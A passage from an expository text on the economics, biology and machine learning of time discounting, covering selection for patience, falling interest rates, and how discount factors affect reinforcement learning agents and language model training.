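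Genes play some part in discounting. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (2025) used data from 134,935 customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. Common genetic variants together accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in discounting, and rare variants may add to this. A person's genetic score adds up the small effects of many variants. In *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* (2025), preadolescents with higher genetic scores for discounting had a stronger preference for smaller, sooner rewards, at least among the 4,972 of mostly European ancestry.

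### Selection for investment in children

Galor and Moav's *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (2002) had already proposed that selection on a related trait started modern economic growth. In its model, parents differ in how much they value the quality of each child (its health and skills) relative to the number of children, and children inherit this preference.

Suppose that parents who care more about quality have 10 per cent fewer children than other parents with the same income, but that their children grow up to earn 20 per cent more. If the number of children people can raise is proportional to their income, the quality-minded families will have 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, children for every one in other families. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, they would make up half of it after about 60 generations.

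In Galor and Moav's theory, the spread of such families raises skills, which speeds up technological progress. Faster progress makes skills more valuable, so all parents invest more in each child and eventually have fewer children. Galor and Moav argue that the roughly 10,000 years between the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution were long enough for such families to spread by natural selection, since dairy-farming populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults over a similar period. The milk example shows that genes can change this quickly under strong selection, but not that genes for investing in children did.

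### Crop yields and long-term orientation

In *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, Galor and Özak (2016) looked for a lasting effect of farming on patience. In their model, people either forage, which brings the same income in both periods of working life, or plant crops, which brings less at first and more later. They have children only in the second period, and the number of children is proportional to their income in that period.

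Suppose that foraging yields 1.2 units of food in each period, while planting yields 1 and then 1.6. With logarithmic utility, people choose to plant if their discount factor is above

ln 1.2 / (ln 1.6 − ln 1.2) = 0.63.

In the model, planters have a third more children than foragers, so they take over the population. This advantage depends on the assumption that going hungry in the first period doesn't reduce the number of children a person has.

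Galor and Özak predict that higher crop yields lead to more patience, but in their model selection alone would have the opposite effect. If planting yielded 1.8 units instead of 1.6, the discount factor above which people plant would fall from 0.63 to 0.45. All planters have the same number of children, so selection would no longer remove people with discount factors between those two values. If discount factors were at first spread evenly between 0 and 1, their long-run average would be 0.72 instead of 0.82. The prediction also depends on the assumption that successful planters learn to be more patient and pass this on to their children.

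To test the prediction, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories a hectare could produce in each part of the world with rain-fed farming and few other inputs. They used potential yields because patient people might have achieved higher actual yields through better farming. To measure patience, they used a 0-to-100 index of long-term orientation, which the psychologist Geert Hofstede first developed from interviews with IBM employees. The index covers thrift and perseverance as well as concern for future rewards, so it can't be converted into a discount rate.

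Across 87 countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in potential crop yield was associated with 7.4 more points of long-term orientation among countries on the same continent. Controlling also for latitude, terrain, access to water and the date farming began raised this to 9.1 points. Latitude was not significantly associated with long-term orientation in these comparisons, although Hansson and Stuart had suggested that harsh winters selected for thrift.

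Migration helps separate the effect of living in a fertile place from that of having ancestors who farmed in one. When Galor and Özak used yields in the places where each country's ancestors had lived, and also controlled for the length of the growing season, the effect rose to 13.3 points, about half a standard deviation of the index. When they included yields in both the country itself and its ancestors' homelands, only the ancestral yields had a significant effect.

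They then compared people born in the same European country whose parents had come from different places. Those whose parents came from countries with higher potential yields were more likely to say that they planned for the future rather than taking each day as it came. Because these people were born in the same country, the difference supports transmission within families or migrant communities, but it doesn't show whether genes or upbringing were responsible.

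The exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1500 offers a further test. It raised potential yields more in some places than in others, depending on which crops they already had. A one-standard-deviation gain in potential yield was associated with about 10 more points of long-term orientation, in addition to the effect of yields before 1500. The effect was at least as strong within the Old World, where there was less migration between continents, so it is less likely to have arisen because patient people moved to places with the best new crops.

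The Columbian Exchange happened only 18 to 25 generations before farming stopped being central to the economy. Galor and Özak think this was long enough for culture to change, and that genetic change is not implausible despite the short time. But in their model, selection alone would make people in high-yield places less patient. Their results are therefore better evidence that rewarding harvests taught people patience than that patient people had more children.

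### Seven centuries of falling interest rates

Stefanski and Trew's evidence comes from real interest rates, or rates after inflation. The economic historian Paul Schmelzing reconstructed these back to the early fourteenth century using the debt of whichever state seemed safest at the time, beginning with Venice and Genoa and ending with the United States. Global rates fell from 11 or 12 per cent a year in the fourteenth century to between 1 and 3 per cent today. Returns on English land fell from about 10 per cent in the thirteenth century to 1 or 2 per cent.

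In standard theory with logarithmic utility, the interest rate equals growth in consumption per person plus the discount rate on utility. Growth was close to zero before 1800 and then rose, which on its own should have raised interest rates. The theory can account for the fall in interest rates only if the average discount rate fell.

Stefanski and Trew's 2023 working paper models family dynasties that each have their own discount factor, which every child inherits exactly. In each 25-year period, a household divides its income between consumption, raising children and buying land. Parents enjoy having children now, but children are also a form of saving because they carry on the family, so patient parents have more of them. Impatient families sell land to patient ones and spend the proceeds.

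A dynasty's growth factor over each 25-year period is proportional to its discount factor. If one family gives benefits 25 years away a weight of 0.2 and another gives them 0.1, the first family's size relative to the second doubles every period. Over the 28 periods from 1300 to 2000, it would grow by a factor of about 270 million.

Stefanski and Trew had no data on patience in 1300, so they worked backwards. They took the spread of discount factors from modern data, and set the average to match the 6.3 per cent a year that shares earned worldwide between 1975 and 2015. They also assumed that discount factors follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between zero and a maximum, here 0.573. If discount factors follow such a curve at one date, the model keeps them on one at every other date. The average t generations after 1300 is then

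0.573 × (4.1 + t) / (57.6 + t),

and the interest rate over 25 years is roughly one divided by this average. The formula gives:

| Year | Average weight on benefits 25 years away | Interest rate per year | Extra growth per generation for a dynasty one standard deviation more patient than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 0.04 | 13.7% | 47% |
| 1500 | 0.11 | 9.4% | 26% |
| 1700 | 0.16 | 7.7% | 19% |
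| 1900 | 0.20 | 6.7% | 15% |
| 2000 | 0.21 | 6.3% | 14% |

In the full model, which also allows for slowing population growth, the interest rate falls by nine percentage points, compared with a trend decline of nearly eleven in Schmelzing's data. With only one dynasty, and therefore no selection, it falls by less than two points. When Stefanski and Trew add economic growth and changing life expectancy, selection still accounts for about 60 to 70 per cent of the trend decline, and for roughly all of the smaller decline between the first and last dates.

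The model explains the change in interest rates better than their level. Its interest rate is 6.3 per cent in 2000 because Stefanski and Trew matched it to the return on shares, while the historical series comes from government debt, which pays much less today. They compare the two series only after setting both to zero in 2000.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed distribution of patience. In the model, about 90 per cent of people in 1300 gave benefits 25 years away a weight below 0.1, which is nearly four standard deviations below today's average. Modern data contain almost nobody this impatient, so the model's figure for 1300 comes from extending the lower tail of the distribution and multiplying it by very large growth differences.

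Running the formula backwards gives an interest rate of about 20 per cent in 1225 and 32 per cent in 1200, and for earlier dates the distribution doesn't exist. But land in England returned about 10 per cent in 1200, according to figures that Stefanski and Trew themselves collect, and land and loans in Egypt returned 9 to 12 per cent in the first three centuries AD. If selection worked as fast as the model requires, something the model doesn't explain must have started it, or greatly sped it up, shortly before 1300.

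The most patient dynasty eventually takes over, though this takes thousands of years. Its discount rate of 2.2 per cent a year is close to Rogers's prediction only by coincidence. The maximum of 0.573 comes from a technical condition and the share of income that people consume, not from kinship. The model therefore doesn't test the golden rule or the 2 per cent rate.

### Do patient Germans have more children?

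Stefanski and Trew tested the link between patience and fertility with a German household survey that asked people in 2008 to rate their general patience from 0 to 10. Another study had checked this question against behaviour in experiments. Stefanski and Trew compared 17,452 heads of household and partners by the number of children living with them in 2008, plus any who joined the household by 2013.

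Among people aged 18 to 40, each extra point of patience was associated with 0.022 more children, after controls for age, income, sex and marital status. For adults of all ages, the figure was 0.012. Both were statistically significant, but patience alone explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in number of children among the younger adults.

The survey doesn't show how many children people had in total. Someone who had two children in her early twenties may have none at home by fifty, while someone who had them in her late thirties may still have both. If patient people start families later, the figures for all ages will overstate how many children they have. Restricting the sample to younger adults avoids most of this problem, but many of them hadn't finished having children.

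Self-reported patience is also a broad measure. A parent who rates herself as patient may be thinking of how she treats toddlers rather than how she saves. Raising children may also have made her more patient. A much better test would be to measure people's patience in an experiment with delayed payments before they have children, then count their children at the end of their reproductive years.

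Even taken at face value, the survey implies slow selection. Among the younger adults, an increase of one standard deviation in patience (2.28 points) is associated with 0.05 more children. That is about 7 per cent of the full sample's average of 0.71 children, and half the advantage in the model for 2000.

Children also inherit patience only in part. If a child's patience has a correlation of about 0.25 with each parent's, and partners don't resemble each other, children keep about half of their parents' average lead in patience over the rest of the population. Average patience then rises by 0.035 standard deviations per generation, or about one standard deviation in 700 years. That would lower interest rates by about half a percentage point, but in the model, selection has to lower them by about seven. If parents passed on patience only through common genetic variants, the fall would be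 about a tenth of a point.

Stefanski and Trew argue that imperfect inheritance could speed up selection, because a few children who are much more patient than their parents would found fast-growing dynasties. The argument holds if those children's descendants stay equally patient. If they drift back towards the average, much of the gain disappears, and Stefanski and Trew leave a full analysis of that case to later research.

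Selection may well have been stronger in the past. Stefanski and Trew cite Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton's study of English wills from 1585 to 1638, in which richer men left more surviving children. The model matches this pattern closely for estates of up to five times the median. But the wills record wealth, not patience, and men could also become rich through inheritance, skill or luck.

### Other reasons for rates to fall

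Life expectancy in England began its long rise centuries after interest rates had started to fall, which counts against the idea that longer lives lowered rates by making people save more. In the version of Stefanski and Trew's model where longer lives have the greatest effect, growth offsets nearly all of that effect, and without selection, interest rates fall by only 0.6 percentage points between 1300 and 2000.

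Lower risk is harder to rule out. Stefanski and Trew point out that none of the safe debts in Schmelzing's chain defaulted, and that Clark found little change in the risk of losing land in England. But a Venetian lender in 1350 couldn't know that he would be repaid, so part of his interest may have compensated him for the risk of default. Protection from theft could also have reduced the return that parents needed. In the earlier example, thieves took half of all savings and spread them over the population. With 25-year generations, ending that theft would lower the required annual return by 2.8 percentage points.

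Stefanski and Trew also show that their model reproduces the rise in English investment from 1300 to about 1800, which they hadn't used to calibrate it. This counts against explanations in which people simply had less reason to borrow. It doesn't distinguish greater patience from greater security, since either would increase investment.

Patience may also have changed because parents taught it. *The Impact of Growth on the Transmission of Patience* (Delli Gatti, Grazzini and colleagues, 2025) models a society of patient lenders and impatient borrowers. Each has one child, so selection through family size can't occur. Parents choose how hard to try to pass on their own level of patience. Growth raises interest rates, which makes patience more rewarding, so parents try harder to raise patient children.

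Using Schmelzing's interest rates and data on growth, Delli Gatti and colleagues found that patience rose after unexpected increases in growth. This result is less convincing because patience in their model equals the growth factor divided by the interest factor, so a slow response of interest rates to growth could look like an increase in patience. For example, if growth rises from 1 to 3 per cent while the interest rate stays at 4 per cent, measured patience rises from 0.971 to 0.990, even if nobody has become more patient.

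The second test avoids this problem. In parts of the United States hit harder by the Great Recession, parents later put less effort into teaching children patience, judging by answers to the World Values Survey. This supports the idea that parents respond to economic conditions, though it doesn't show how patient the children became.

Growth can't explain most of the long fall in interest rates this way, because rates were already falling during centuries with almost no growth. Delli Gatti and colleagues present their theory as explaining fluctuations around the trend that Stefanski and Trew attribute to selection. But if parents can change their children's patience within a generation, a change in average patience is not by itself evidence of selection.

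### Education and small families

Recent genetic evidence suggests that selection may now favour impatience. In *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, Fieder and Huber (2026) studied 2,713 men and 2,980 women of European ancestry in the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study. People with higher genetic scores for discounting tended to have lower genetic scores for education. They also tended to have genetic scores associated with an earlier first birth and more children.

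These are correlations between genetic scores, so they don't show that impatience itself leads to larger families. The same variants may affect schooling, and people who leave school earlier often start families earlier. The scores also come from modern populations, and variants that are associated with small families today could have had the opposite effect in 1600.

Stefanski and Trew distinguish changes in fertility over time from differences between individuals, in reply to the objection that richer societies have fewer children. In their model, the rising cost of raising children reduces everyone's fertility, but patient people still have more children than impatient ones. They cite studies in which unexpected income from the American fracking boom and North Sea oil led people to have more children. People in those studies received the extra money without having to wait for it, but patient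 people often earn more by spending longer in education, which can delay their first child and leave less time to have others.

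## Why shorter horizons can help reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, researchers can experiment with patience in a way they can't with medieval families. They set the discount factor and compare the results, and have often found that an agent does better on a long task if its training gives distant rewards less weight than the task itself does.

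### Reward, value and the effective horizon

At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Training aims to increase the return, a discounted sum of the rewards to come:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Fisher's reproductive value has the same form, with births as the rewards and the animal's age as the state.

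*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two mathematical reasons for using a discount factor below 1. Such a factor keeps the return finite in a task that never ends, and it ensures that standard methods of calculating values converge on an answer.

If every step gives a reward of 1, the return is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Researchers call this number the effective horizon and treat it as roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. It is 100 for a factor of 0.99 and about 333 for 0.997. The horizon isn't a sharp limit, since a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37 when the factor is 0.99. Its length in time depends on the step, which may be a fraction of a second for a robot or a turn for a chess program.

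### Two discount factors

The discount factor used in training can differ from the one in the objective. Suppose a company judges a warehouse robot by the number of parcels it moves in 10,000 steps, with the last parcel counting as much as the first. Its engineers can still train the robot with a discount factor of 0.99. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, call the factor in the objective the evaluation factor and the one used to find a policy the guidance factor.

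If the agent knew exactly what each action would lead to, a lower guidance factor could only save computing time. Usually it has to estimate this from limited data, and its errors matter more the further ahead it plans. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the loss in value from using an estimated model is at most

Rmax × [1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2 Rmax × ε/(1 − γ)².

Here γₑ is the evaluation factor, γ is the guidance factor, and Rmax is the largest possible reward per step. The term ε, which measures the error in the model, halves when the amount of data quadruples.

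The first part of the sum is the loss from ignoring distant reward, which disappears when the two discount factors are equal. The second part is the loss from model errors. If the model is wrong about where an action leads, the agent can misjudge the value of everything that follows by up to a whole horizon's worth of reward. It can make such a mistake at every step of the horizon, so this loss grows with the square of the horizon. For the same ε, it is 100 times larger at a discount factor of 0.99 than at 0.9, because the horizon is ten times longer.

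Suppose the evaluation factor is 0.99, the largest reward is 1 and ε is 0.01. The bound then works out as follows:

| Guidance factor | Horizon | Ignored reward | Model errors | Total | Total with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 90 | 2 | 92 | 91 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The best horizon is 25 steps with the original data and 50 with four times as much. The formula gives worst-case bounds, which are very loose. The total available reward is 100, so the agent can't lose more than that, and a bound of 200 provides no information. Even with ten states and two actions, reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 68,000 observations of each action in each state. The formula explains why a shorter horizon can help, but it isn't useful for choosing one.

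Jiang and colleagues also explain the benefit as protection against overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents of its data for real patterns. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies. With a discount factor of zero, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be best, regardless of where the learner estimates that actions lead. As the factor rises, more policies could be best, depending on those estimates, and close to 1 there are at least 256. With so many candidates, one can easily look best by luck.

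### Experiments with limited data

To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of that size, each with an evaluation factor of 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 runs of experience, each ten steps long. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed at or below about 0.65, a horizon of three steps. However, these problems favour short horizons. Every action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so its effects soon fade and looking far ahead gains little.

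A harder test used RockSample, a simulated exploration task whose episodes last hundreds of steps. This time the planner had an accurate model of the task but could simulate only a limited number of futures before each move. It always earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn values directly, without a model. In temporal-difference learning, the agent moves its estimate V for the current state towards r + γV′, the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The gap it tries to close is

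r + γV′ − V.

Multiplying this by γₑ/γ and rearranging gives

(γₑ/γ) r + γₑV′ − V − [(γₑ − γ)/γ] V.

Apart from a rescaling of rewards, learning with the lower factor γ is equivalent to learning with the higher factor γₑ and adding a penalty of (γₑ − γ)/(2γ) times V², which pulls every value estimate V towards zero. For example, lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to keeping 0.99 and adding a penalty of 0.05V². Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularisation, and use it to curb extreme estimates based on little data.

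In small grid worlds, a lower discount factor made value estimates more accurate when data were scarce. It helped less when the data covered some states much better than others, because the penalty it imposes has little effect on states the agent rarely visits. An ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters, which has nothing to do with time, worked about as well.

Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them on total undiscounted reward. With the full 200,000 steps, discount factors of around 0.99 were best. With less experience, lower factors generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot. So an agent trained to look about five steps ahead could earn more over a whole episode than one trained to look much further. Results varied widely between robots, and Amit and colleagues recommend trying several factors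 for each task.

### How far ahead recent agents look

The trade-off persists even with better models. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings and normally looks six steps ahead. The researchers varied this horizon in four control tasks without retraining the agent. The best horizons were between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the agent did 9 to 86 per cent worse than at six steps in three of the four tasks, because prediction errors had built up. Planning also took more than three times as long.

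Some researchers assume that the training horizon should be shorter than the task. *XQCfD* (2026) sets it to a fifth of the episode's length, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. A 500-step episode therefore gets a horizon of 100 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts another program's settings while it runs, higher discount factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

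A short horizon does the most harm when an agent must do something unrewarding before it can earn a reward. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information with one that plans only for reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two behaved identically in tasks that required several observations, because discounting had removed the benefit of the later ones. With 0.99, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in a diagnosis task and 22 in a gambling task. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) likewise rules out lowering the discount factor when an agent must reach a distant goal with no reward along the way.

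### Why language models usually train without discounting

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and often the only reward comes at the end, for example for a correct answer. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1. The return stays finite because every answer ends, and a correct answer earns the same reward whatever its length. With a factor of 0.999 per token, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would earn 37% of the reward, and one of 2,000 tokens only 14%. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that even starting below 1 and raising the factor during training would be impractical, because it would suppress the correctness reward that training is meant to use.

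Discounting can be useful when designers want shorter answers. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) discounted the reward for correctness by the number of tokens a model used for reasoning. They proved that if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy is the most accurate one, and discounting only favours shorter reasoning among equally accurate policies. Suppose one way of reasoning takes 1,000 tokens and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another takes 500 and is right 80 per cent of the time. Training favours the longer one if the discount factor is above about 0.99976, and the shorter, less accurate one if it is below that.

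On school mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters used 22 per cent fewer tokens after discounted training, and its accuracy stayed at 91 per cent. Another model, Phi-4, shortened its answers to Olympiad problems by a third, while its accuracy fell from 36.9 to 35.7 per cent. Ayoub and colleagues reported only settings that had matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, so the results show what careful tuning can achieve. In a separate experiment, stronger discounting reduced accuracy.

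In *GEM* (2025), a small model learned to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". Lower factors led it to use fewer guesses and approach the efficient strategy of halving the range each time. But in harder tasks, the extra steps may be necessary. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained language models to carry out requests across several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. Here a step was a whole turn, in which the model acts and sees the result. The factor made a large difference to the share of tasks completed:

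| Model size (parameters) | Factor of 0.95 per turn | No discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68% | 72% |
| 9 billion | 68% | 78% |
| 35 billion | 65% | 79% |

With a discount factor of 0.95, a useful action 20 turns before success gets only 36 per cent of the credit for that success. Among successful attempts at a task, the shortest almost always gets the most credit, so the models learned to finish early. Ma and colleagues call this a length tax and found that it did the most harm on medium and hard tasks. In *Back to the Definition* (2026), raising the factor from 0.8 to 0.99 improved scores from 76.3 to 81.0 in a simulated online shop, but only from 95.6 to 96.9 in household tasks.

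Jiang and colleagues' theory suggests why the best discount factors are so high here. Ma and colleagues' method runs each attempt to the end and checks the result, so it doesn't rely on a model's estimates of distant reward. A lower factor would therefore suppress few errors while still giving less weight to later reward. *Turn-PPO* (2025) trained language models with a learned value function, which can make such errors, and found that a factor of 0.99 per turn worked best. The factor per token had to stay at 1. Over a thousand tokens, even 0.99 would shrink the final reward to less than a twenty-thousandth of its value.

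### What this shares with impatience in animals

The closest parallel is the blue jays in Stephens and Anderson's experiment. Their rule was based only on the next reward, yet in natural patches it gave the highest long-run intake. A robot trained with a discount factor of 0.8 can also do well when scored without discounting, but this is because the low factor limits the damage from poor estimates, whereas the jays' rule works because it suits the way patches are laid out.

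Sozou also explains animal impatience by uncertainty, but the uncertainty is about whether the reward will still be there. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the distant reward is available, but the planner is bad at predicting how to get it. More data should make the planner more patient, whereas a bird that learns exactly how likely crows are to strip a bush still has to allow for that risk. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) gives both uncertain outcomes and limited capacity for long-range prediction as reasons for discounting, and both could well apply to an animal.

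Robson and Samuelson's warning about counting a risk twice also applies to machines. If a robot's model already includes a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, its designers shouldn't also lower the discount factor to allow for breakdowns. Population growth, the other biological reason for discounting, has no equivalent in these experiments. The company in the earlier example values the robot's last parcel as much as its first.

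### Does a low training factor make an agent impatient?

The discount factor can change which reward an agent chooses. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.70 now, so an agent that learns the values correctly will take the early one. With a factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth 1.81, so the agent will wait.

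But the discount factor alone doesn't show what an agent has learned to prefer. Amit and colleagues showed that training with a factor of 0.9 produces exactly the same agent as training with a factor of 0.99 and the penalty on large values, if the rewards and learning rate in the second case are suitably adjusted. If the factor revealed the agent's preference, the same agent would have two different preferences.

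An agent's behaviour in one environment doesn't show how much it values later rewards either. Jiang and colleagues proved that any policy that is best with a low discount factor is also best with a higher one in a suitably slower version of the same world. For example, if the slower world keeps the agent where it is on 10 out of every 11 steps, whatever it does, the best policy there for a factor of 0.99 is the same as the best policy for 0.9 in the original world. An observer would need to see how the agent's choices change with the delay before a reward.

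Even a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tests this with a game in which an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current round and raises it in the next, so an agent trained only for immediate reward should never cooperate. The paper concludes that short-sightedness is "non-trivial to implement".

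In language models, the discount factor used in training can be almost unrelated to the model's choices about time. A factor applied to tokens penalises long answers, but it doesn't distinguish a short answer that recommends saving for a pension from an equally short one that recommends a holiday.

Tests of how these models choose between money now and money later give inconsistent results. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates between an eighth and a third of people's. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards the present, but made one with 8 billion parameters more patient. When the task required money within one to five years, the smaller model still chose a ten-year investment about half the time, and its choice depended mainly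 on the order of the options. The best models tested chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't respond consistently to longer delays or larger rewards for waiting. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues used future-oriented prompts to get reasoning models to choose later rewards. A prompt can therefore change how patient a model appears without changing the discount factor its developers used in training.

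## Discount factors chosen by evolution, population-based training and meta-gradients

Engineers can set a discount factor by hand or let an outer loop choose it. An outer loop is a process that selects or tunes a learning agent's settings while the agent learns. In the biological models, the outer loop is natural selection. With an artificial outer loop, researchers can record how the discount factor changes from one round of selection to the next.

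### Robots that forage and mate

Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, simulated groups of four small wheeled robots in an arena 2.5 metres square, with 4 to 16 batteries. The robots lost energy at every step and died if they ran out. To reproduce, two robots had to face each other and exchange genes over an infrared link. Robots that mated often and with plenty of energy tended to have more offspring in the random draw for the next generation, and nobody scored them separately. A life lasted up to 1,200 steps, or nearly five minutes, and evolution ran for 1,000 generations.

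The robots inherited 51 genes but none of their parents' learning, so each had to learn to forage and mate from scratch. Five genes controlled the choice between foraging and mating, 42 determined extra rewards that guided learning, and four set the parameters of the learning method. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007), a thesis about the same kind of robot, includes the discount factor among the parameters that evolution can tune. The others are the learning rate, the amount of exploration and how far back an agent spreads the credit for a reward.

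The biological models predict little discounting in these robots. Early births gained no advantage from population growth, because each generation replaced the last all at once and early and late offspring had the same chance of being drawn for the next generation. The only remaining reason to discount was the risk of running out of energy.

The thesis emphasises results about other parameters. Exploration quickly evolved to zero, so the robots always took the action they rated highest. Robots that mated more often tended to spread credit back over fewer steps, which Elfwing attributes to the extra rewards they inherited. If a battery is 30 steps away and capturing it earns a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 makes it worth only 0.04 at the start, which gives the robot very little to learn from. A robot that also inherits a reward for getting closer to batteries gets useful feedback at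 every step. With ideal extra rewards, it could choose correctly by looking one step ahead.

Evolution can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour by changing what an agent finds rewarding instead of how much it discounts. Robson and Samuelson similarly suppose that evolution gave people tastes for food and status. An evolved discount factor is hard to interpret without knowing which rewards evolved with it.

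Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, evolved extra rewards together with the learning parameters, including the discount factor. One test was the mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine must back away from a hill to build up enough speed to climb it. According to the thesis, the best evolved combination improved performance at the start of learning more than tenfold and reached reliable behaviour more than 60 times as fast. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the discount factor. Later work such as *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) concentrates on how the rewards evolve.

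The 2014 robots also evolved differences in how much they waited. A robot that saw both a battery and the back of another robot could go for the battery or wait for the other robot to turn round. In one population, some robots, called foragers, spent less than 1 per cent of their lives waiting, while others, called trackers, spent 21.5 per cent. Robots averaged about 16 offspring each in a population of only foragers and about 20 in one of only trackers. But foragers did better than trackers when foragers were rare, because the others would wait for them. The mix was stable at about 25 per cent foragers. The difference came from the five genes that choose between behaviours, so it isn't evidence about discount factors, but it shows that selection doesn't always produce a single level of willingness to wait.

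### Copying successful agents during training

Evolution of this kind is slow because every generation has to learn everything again. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined selection with uninterrupted training:

1. Train many agents in parallel, each with its own settings.
2. After a while, score each agent on the measure that matters.
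3. Replace a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one, including everything it has learned.
4. Alter the copied settings slightly, then go back to training.

Because a copy inherits what the original has learned, a setting only has to suit the current stage of training. In the reinforcement learning experiments, populations had 10 to 80 agents, and each agent trained for 1 to 10 million steps between rounds of selection. In one version, an agent in the bottom fifth copied one from the top fifth and multiplied each setting by 0.8 or 1.2. On 15 three-dimensional tasks, the best agent averaged 106 per cent of human performance, compared with 93 per cent when the same number of agents trained with random fixed settings.

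Jaderberg and colleagues didn't tune the discount factor. (Multiplying 0.99 by 1.2 would give a factor above 1, so the discount factor has to be changed in a different way.) Earlier that year, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) had used a similar method in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* to tune settings that included the discount factor. They trained 12 agents at a time on video games and selected among them every 100 episodes. The best agent continued unchanged. Copies filled the other 11 places, with higher-scoring agents more likely to be copied, and each setting in a copy had a 10 per cent chance of a small random change. At a discount factor of 0.99, a typical change altered the agent's horizon by about 5 per cent.

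The outer loop's goal differed from what the agents learned to maximise. In Tetris, the agents received a discounted reward for keeping the stack free of holes, but the outer loop counted completed lines. In the Atari games, the agents learned from rewards limited to between −1 and 1, but the outer loop counted the actual points. All the discount factors started near 0.99:

| Game | Path of the discount factor | Final average | Final horizon | Final score without tuning | Final score with tuning |
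|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris with only S and Z pieces | stable | 0.9908 | 109 steps | 263 | 345 |
| Tetris on a small board | fell to about 0.98, then rose | 0.9886 | 88 steps | 4,900 | 9,000 |
| Alien | fell, then rose | 0.9953 | 213 steps | 1,370 | 3,798 |
| Amidar | stable | 0.9880 | 83 steps | 762 | 1,395 |
| Assault | rose throughout | 0.9973 | 370 steps | 2,415 | 4,529 |

In the Atari games, the agents chose an action about 15 times a second, so the final horizon was about 25 seconds in Assault but less than 6 in Amidar. The same outer loop, with the same starting value, produced quite different discount factors in different games. Each path comes from only 12 agents that kept copying one another, so small changes such as the one from 0.99 to 0.9880 could be due to chance.

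The higher scores also do not show that longer horizons helped. Scores improved by 83 per cent in Amidar, where the discount factor ended slightly below its starting value, and by 88 per cent in Assault, where it rose most. The outer loop also tuned four other settings and copied what the most successful agents had learned.

Elfwing and colleagues also tested selection from poor starting settings, with a discount factor of 0.8 and exploration that declined too slowly. In the S-and-Z version of Tetris, agents that started with these settings averaged only 3 points at the end of training without selection and 270 with it. Selection can therefore make up for poor starting settings, though this test changed exploration as well as the discount factor.

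### Patient about goals, impatient about the ball

Population-based training also raised the discount factor in a simulated game of two-a-side soccer. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 agents that played with and against one another. A match lasted up to 45 seconds and players acted every twentieth of a second, so a goal could come up to 900 steps after the start. The outer loop used only match results, and could replace an agent whose expected win rate against another agent had fallen below 47 per cent.

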